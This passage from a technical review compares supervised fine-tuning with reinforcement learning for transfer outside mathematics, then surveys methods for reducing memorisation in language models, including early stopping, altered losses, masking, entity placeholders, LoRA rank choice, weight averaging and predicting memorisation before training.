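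2. As many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,600.
3. As many solutions as RL had produced altogether, right or wrong, about 138,000.

The solutions came from the RL-trained model itself, the stronger Qwen3-14B, or a mixture. The table gives average scores on twelve tests outside mathematics. The untuned model scored 33.8 and the RL-trained model 43.8.

| Source of the solutions | One correct solution per problem | About 138,000 solutions |
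|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT matched RL when trained on 138,000 solutions from the RL-trained model, and the 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL. That lead is about one standard error, and Hou and colleagues chose the mixture after seeing the scores of several. On a second model, Qwen3-8B, the best mixture was 50/50 and scored 42.6, compared with 42.5 for RL. These results are better evidence that the two methods perform equally well than that SFT outperforms RL.

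The original gap between SFT and RL may also have been narrower than it looks. With one solution per problem, the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored about 1% on both versions of MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would give around 10%. These two tests account for 6.3 points of the 8.9-point gap between that model and RL. On the other ten tests, that model averaged 41.7, RL averaged 44.7, and SFT on a 70/30 mixture with one solution per problem averaged 44.5. Some of the gain from larger datasets may therefore have come from learning to give a readable answer.

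When Hou and colleagues kept the computation fixed and repeated a smaller set of solutions for several epochs, scores outside mathematics fell. This seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding on repetition, but the two studies used different kinds of fresh data. Ren and colleagues used new problems, each seen once, while Hou and colleagues used new solutions to the same problems, and both their fresh and repeated versions returned to each problem about eight times. Returning to a problem may therefore help, and returning to it with a different solution may help more. Because the models, learning rates and solution lengths also differed, confirming this would take a single experiment that varied both how often problems repeat and whether their solutions change.

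Adding the 138,000 solutions improved transfer even though 71% of them ended in a wrong answer and SFT trained the model to reproduce them in full. Qwen3-32B graded a sample and rated the intermediate steps as correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with correct ones made no real difference, with an average of 43.4 instead of 43.7. The model therefore did not improve by memorising answers. The human-written solutions, by contrast, did harm, which suggests that complete reasoning matters more for transfer than a correct final answer.

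### Rare methods of solution

Hou and colleagues think larger datasets help because they contain more ways of solving a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, and it identified 138, from completing the square to the pigeonhole principle. A few were very common, but many were rare. With one solution per problem, 101 of the methods appeared at least 100 times, and with eight solutions per problem, 132 did.

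That count would rise even if the extra solutions were no more varied than the first, because eight times as much data makes every method appear about eight times as often. In a better test, Hou and colleagues trained a model only on solutions that used the more common methods, then counted how often it used the rare ones on MMLU-Pro. It used them 455 times and was right in 40 of those cases. The model trained on all the methods used them 550 times and was right in 108.

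Training on rare methods therefore made the model use them more often and more successfully. But MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so 68 more correct answers would raise the score by only roughly half a percentage point. Unless rare methods also help in ways the labels miss, they can explain only a small part of a five-point gain.

Their theory suggests why SFT would neglect such methods. SFT strengthens each method in proportion to how often it appears in the examples, while RL, in their simplified model, rewards every correct method equally. The threshold in their theorem, $1/\log K$ for $K$ methods, applies to a method's share of the training answers. With 100 methods it would be about 22%, so at most four methods could reach it. Collecting more solutions from the same source makes each method appear more often but doesn't change its share.

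### Where the solutions came from

The main objection to this result is that SFT may only have copied what another model learned through RL, since at least 90% of the data in the best runs on Qwen2.5-7B came from such a model. With the same number of solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, the average reached only 36.7, although Qwen3-14B is the stronger model. The same doubt applied to SFT on worked reasoning in the card game, and it applies to Ren and colleagues' results, since Qwen3-32B's training included RL.

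Hou and colleagues respond to a related criticism that their method is really distillation, the transfer of a skill from a teacher model to a student. They point out that they selected the solutions by their own criteria and tested on subjects outside the training data. This answers what to call the method, but a developer would still need to run RL first.

The experiment shows that the SFT loss can produce a model that transfers as well as one trained with RL. It also suggests that solutions work best when they resemble what the student would write. After SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B trailed RL by 7.1 points, but Qwen3-8B, which is from the same family as Qwen3-14B, trailed by only 2.8. The evidence still lacks a comparison with SFT on 138,000 solutions that the base model wrote before any RL. That comparison would show how much of the transfer depends on having many solutions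 in the student's own style and how much on what RL added to them.

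## Stopping rules, altered losses, masking and small updates

Training on many worked solutions suits mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Developers with hospital notes or company emails need methods that work on any text. Most such methods come from privacy research, where researchers usually measure whether a model repeats its training text, but not whether it handles new episodes better.

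### Stopping when copying starts

In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) fine-tuned eight models with 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples, for up to eight epochs. After each epoch they gave the model 12, 16 or 20 tokens of a training example and checked whether it reproduced the next 20 exactly. Copying rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation loss or task performance reached its best value, much as it did in the hospital experiment.

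Partial copying gives an earlier warning. The n-gram score is the share of four-, five- and six-token sequences in the true continuation that also appear in the model's output, in any order. A 20-token continuation contains 17 + 16 + 15 = 48 such sequences. If the model gets the first eight tokens right and then diverges, it reproduces 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 of them and scores 25%. Examples that the model would copy in full after the next epoch usually already had higher scores than examples it never copied. Slack and Al Moubayed therefore stop training when the average score on the training set passes 20%, a threshold they chose after trying several.

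### Penalising or skipping tokens

Slack and Al Moubayed also put the idea into the training loss, by adding a penalty for sequences that become much more probable than they were before fine-tuning:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_{g} \big[\max\{0,\; p_\theta(g) - p_{\theta_0}(g) - \tau\}\big]^2$$

Here $p_\theta(g)$ and $p_{\theta_0}(g)$ are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models assign to the sequence $g$, $\tau$ is the rise allowed without penalty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\tau = 0.1$, a sequence whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.65 adds $0.25\lambda$ to the loss, and one that rises to 0.15 adds nothing. The original model must run alongside the fine-tuned one during training, which adds computation.

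They compared this with the goldfish loss, which Hans and colleagues proposed in 2024. It leaves some tokens out of the loss:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The factor $m_t$ is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for every other token. If training skips a quarter of the tokens, a 20-token passage contains about five that the model has never learned to predict in that context. If it has a 50% chance of guessing each one correctly, it will complete the passage about 3% of the time. Training must skip the same tokens in every epoch, or the model will eventually train on all of them.

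The results for Pythia 12B, averaged over question answering, summarisation and instruction-following, were as follows:

| Method | Training examples copied | Performance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.8% | – |
| Stopping at a score of 20 | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| N-gram penalty | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| Goldfish loss | 7.5% | 4.4% |

Slack and Al Moubayed describe the drop in performance from the stopping rule as minimal, but it was the largest among the three methods. The rule ends all learning, while the altered losses let training continue. Stopping early could reduce performance even more where useful skills take longer to develop, as in the mathematics experiments in which repeated passes improved transfer.

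The copying figures are also unusually regular. For Llama 3 8B, the three methods left 45%, 30% and 35% of the original copying, and each method's percentage was the same for every type of task, to the nearest percentage point. Averages over ten random runs would normally vary more between tasks, so the exact sizes of the reductions need an independent check.

All the performance tests used held-out examples from the training datasets, so they don't show whether any of the methods improved transfer. The n-gram methods also act on wording, and a forecast of "rise" or "fall" is too short to contain a four-token sequence they could count or penalise. The goldfish loss either skips that word, so the model learns nothing from the outcome, or trains on it as usual. The penalty could also hold back useful learning, because it doesn't distinguish a standard treatment from a patient's address when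 both sequences have become more probable.

### Masking details in the training text

Randomised masking changes the data but not the loss. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) applied it to 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron, in which one address appeared 879 times. They kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced every repeat with an invented address of the same form, so kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org.

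They then prompted the models with 16,000 pieces of ordinary web text. Of the 24,480 real addresses in the data, the number that appeared in the output, averaged over training, fell from about 75 to about 12. Joshi and Smith report a reduction of 81%, but these averages give 84%. Perplexity rose by 5.7%. Deleting the headers that contained repeated addresses worked less well, leaving about 21 addresses and raising perplexity by 24%. Joshi and Smith describe the text used to measure perplexity as held-out emails in one place and Wikipedia articles in another, so it is unclear which the model became worse at predicting. Neither kind of text would test whether the model had learned a transferable pattern.

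The method removes repetition, so it doesn't help with a detail that appears only once, such as the result of one patient's biopsy. Its replacements are also false, which matters little for an email address, but an invented date or test result could teach the model a relation that does not exist.

Masking can even increase memorisation if it removes the wrong thing. Researchers at OpenAI, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, added invented customer records to a dataset of bank queries. Each answer had to include the customer's four-digit code. In one version the input showed the code, and in the other the word "redacted" replaced it in the input but not in the answer. They measured memory of the code by its exposure:

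$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 N - \log_2 r$$

There are $N = 10{,}000$ possible codes, and $r$ is the correct code's rank when the model orders them from most to least probable. Exposure is 13.3 if the correct code ranks first and 1 if it ranks in the middle.

GPT-OSS-20B memorised little through repetition when the input showed the code. Its median exposure was below 1.2 after 64 repetitions, close to chance, but reached the maximum by 16 repetitions when the input hid the code. The model that had seen the codes had learned to copy them from the input, and when testers substituted a different code, it gave the new one every time.

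This is one of the few experiments on memorisation that also changed the input, although copying a code is about the simplest pattern a model can learn. It suggests that developers masking records of real events should hide a company's name and keep its profit figures. The model can then learn to predict the share-price move from the figures, as long as the remaining details do not identify the company. If developers instead hide the figures and keep the share-price move as the training answer, the model can only associate the move with whatever identifies the episode.

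The order of the data also affected what the model memorised. With a constant learning rate, codes that appeared eight times in the last fifth of training had a median exposure of 13.3, compared with 3.7 for codes in the first fifth. When the learning rate decayed, as it usually does, the median was 1.3 for late codes and 8.8 for early ones. A low copying rate can therefore depend on when the tested examples appeared in training.

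### Removing names from pretraining

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with numbered placeholders. A program restored the names in the model's answers. The researchers used the placeholders when pretraining models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and again during fine-tuning and testing, so a developer cannot simply add the method at the fine-tuning stage.

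The models could recall almost nothing about named entities but became better at answering from supplied text. Cohen and colleagues also varied the share of detected names that they replaced, and tried adding the method later, through continued pretraining of an ordinary model. The table gives accuracy for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

| Names replaced | Recall from memory | Answers from supplied text | Common-sense questions |
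|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 43.1 | 55.6 |
| Half | 20.9 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Three quarters | 9.0 | 47.3 | 58.4 |
| All | 2.9 | 48.1 | 60.8 |
| All, in continued pretraining only | 28.5 | 46.8 | 58.9 |

(The individual scores for supplied text average 50.6 with no names replaced and 55.6 with all of them replaced, not 43.1 and 48.1, but the gain of five points is the same.)

Continued pretraining (last row) achieved only 18% of the reduction in recall but 74% of the improvement in answers from supplied text. Replacing half the names from the start reduced recall much more but barely improved the use of supplied text. Losing stored facts and learning to use evidence are therefore partly separate effects, though the method's name covers both. The comparison has no model that continued training on ordinary text for equally long, so some of the gain in the last row may come from the extra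 training.

Cohen and colleagues also tested abilities other than recall. When a search of Wikipedia failed to find the relevant passage, the model trained without names scored 62.7 and the ordinary one 54.3, on a scale that combines precision and coverage. Leaving real names in the test questions lowered the accuracy of the model trained without names on a fact-checking test from 93.8% to 89.6%, a modest loss given that it had trained on placeholders. But the researchers had fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training questions, so most of the scores come from in-distribution tests.

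The drawback is that the model needs a source for nearly every fact about the world. The method also keeps dates and numbers, which could still identify a hospital admission or an earnings report. Replacing whole events with letters, as in the logic puzzles, removes more identifying detail.

### Training fewer weights

LoRA limits how much fine-tuning can change a model, which might reduce memorisation. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers published after GPT-2's training period. When each text appeared 20 times, a plagiarism detector classified more than half of the passages generated after full fine-tuning as paraphrases of training text. With rank-16 LoRA the rate was close to zero, and the model's output was only slightly less similar to the reference texts.

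However, Wang and Li report the same learning rate for all methods, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), full fine-tuning solved 20.4% of problems that combine two learned steps, with 64 attempts allowed per problem. LoRA solved 4.8% at the same learning rate and about 17.6% at four times that rate. Some of the reduction in Wang and Li's experiment may therefore have occurred because LoRA learned less of everything.

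Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They trained models on medical questions mixed with real patient records, 30% of which were repeated ten times. At similar accuracy, Llama 3.2 3B copied less of the records with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so LoRA's advantage did not come only from learning less. LoRA also reduced copying by up to a factor of ten in federated learning, where several institutions train on their own data and share only the updated weights.

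The rank made a large difference. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 3B reproduced 50 tokens of a record exactly, and its accuracy on medical tests, in per cent:

| LoRA rank | Copying, unrepeated records | Copying, repeated records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 21.1 | 51.1 |
| 128 | 0.42 | 37.4 | 51.0 |
| 256 | 0.57 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
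| 1,024 | 0.63 | 49.8 | 53.0 |

LoRA alone does not prevent memorisation, since at high ranks the model copied half of the repeated records. Lowering the rank from 256 to 16 removed almost all the copying and reduced accuracy by 3 points. Bossy and colleagues also lowered the learning rate as the rank increased, so the table does not isolate the effect of rank.

Adding the goldfish loss to LoRA reduced copying further. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, did the same and also raised accuracy. Adding random noise to the input representations did not help.

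The patient records were unrelated to the exam questions, so memorising them could hardly have affected the accuracy of the answers. This design is useful for measuring privacy, but it can't show whether LoRA stops a model from memorising the answers it trains on. Two of the medical tests used question sets absent from training, which is only a mild shift from the training data.

The choice of which matrices to update also affects memorisation. In a transformer's attention layers, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, applied rank-1 LoRA to one type of matrix at a time while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on reports of drug side effects. A membership-inference test separated training examples from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.80 for the value matrices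 and 0.77 for the output matrices, compared with 0.68 for the query and key matrices. But in the original LoRA experiments, updating the value and output matrices also improved performance most on a database task, so leaving them out might reduce useful learning as well as memorisation.

LoRA shows no clear advantage over full fine-tuning in direct tests of transfer. LoRA's best score on the two-step problems was slightly lower than full fine-tuning's. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), full fine-tuning beat LoRA at every rank when models had to follow multi-step procedures in areas such as travel and insurance. The best possible rank-128 approximation captured only 42.5% of the change that full fine-tuning made to the weights, measured by the sum of squares.

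Very high ranks can also hurt performance. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports out-of-distribution scores of about 41.4 at ranks 16, 32 and 64, but 38.9 at rank 128. In-distribution scores fell by only about one point. The out-of-distribution score barely changed between ranks 16 and 64, while copying in Bossy and colleagues' experiment rose from 0.3% to 21.1% over the same range. The two experiments used different models and data, but comparing them gives no sign that less copying goes with better transfer.

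### Averaging the old and new weights

A developer can also undo part of the update after training. Weight averaging moves each weight some of the way back towards its original value:

$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,(W - W_0)$$

$W_0$ is the weight before fine-tuning and $W$ is the weight after it. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.80 to 1.00 becomes 0.90. Wortsman and colleagues proposed this averaging method, WiSE-FT, in 2022 to make fine-tuned image models cope better with distribution shift. It needs no further training, and the resulting model is no larger or slower than the original.

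Tests of averaging measure retained abilities and transfer rather than copying, unlike the tests of most methods above. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model fine-tuned to recognise 200 kinds of bird had become worse at recognising others. In one test, averaging with $\alpha = 0.5$ raised its accuracy on held-out birds from 71.6% to 82.3%, while accuracy on the trained kinds went from 91.1% to 91.5%.

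*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that averaging weights after SFT helped models solve more competition problems when they had several attempts, an ability that the over-memorised mathematics models partly lost. RL starting from the averaged weights also reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data. The gain may come from restoring a wider range of solutions.

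Averaging can remove useful learning as well as reduce forgetting. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) compared averaging with methods that restrict the update during training, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT and Wikipedia text. At the same level of forgetting, the restricted updates learned slightly more on average, but with three runs per method, the differences could have been due to chance. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) combined averaging with a loss that gives more weight to examples the original model already handles well. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the combination did better than averaging alone.

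These experiments don't show how much memorised text remains after averaging. Better performance on unfamiliar birds could come entirely from recovering what the model knew before fine-tuning, even if the model still remembered its training examples.

### Predicting memorisation before training

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, try to identify the passages a model will copy before it trains on them:

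1. They fine-tune one model on a million passages and record which ones it can reproduce, giving it 50 tokens and checking the next 50. They exclude passages that the original model could already complete.
2. They use the original model to measure how surprising each passage is and how quickly the model would learn it. They also measure how well the text compresses.
3. They train a classifier to predict memorisation from these measurements, then apply it to new data.

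To measure how quickly the model learns a passage $x$, they make one small update on it, record the drop in loss and discard the update:

$$\Delta L(x) = L(\theta; x) - L\big(\theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; x);\, x\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the update. Across six kinds of text, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.999 for Pythia 1.4B. It also worked well on most kinds of text and models it had not trained on, so a developer might not need a trial run for each new dataset.

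Borkar and colleagues then removed the 10% of passages with the highest predicted risk and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on the rest. The table gives the percentage of passages memorised:

| Data | All passages | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 3.72 | 3.65 | 1.87 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87 | 4.54 | 2.90 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
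| Books | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0 |
| General web text | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 |

Perplexity on new text from the same source rose only slightly, by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 1.7 points. The five tests measure the model's general abilities, not transfer.

The small loss in performance makes sense given what the model memorised. On the mathematical pages, Borkar and colleagues compared memorised passages with others that the model learned equally fast. Among the fastest-learned passages, the eight-token sequences in the median memorised passage appeared elsewhere in the data 4,700 times in total, compared with 35 times for the median passage that wasn't memorised. Much of what the classifier flags is therefore probably standard wording, which a model can lose with little effect on its performance.

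For the same reason, the classifier could miss the episodes that matter most for forecasting or diagnosis. An unusual patient's note may share little wording with other notes and get a low risk score, even though repeated training on it still teaches the model how that patient's illness ended.
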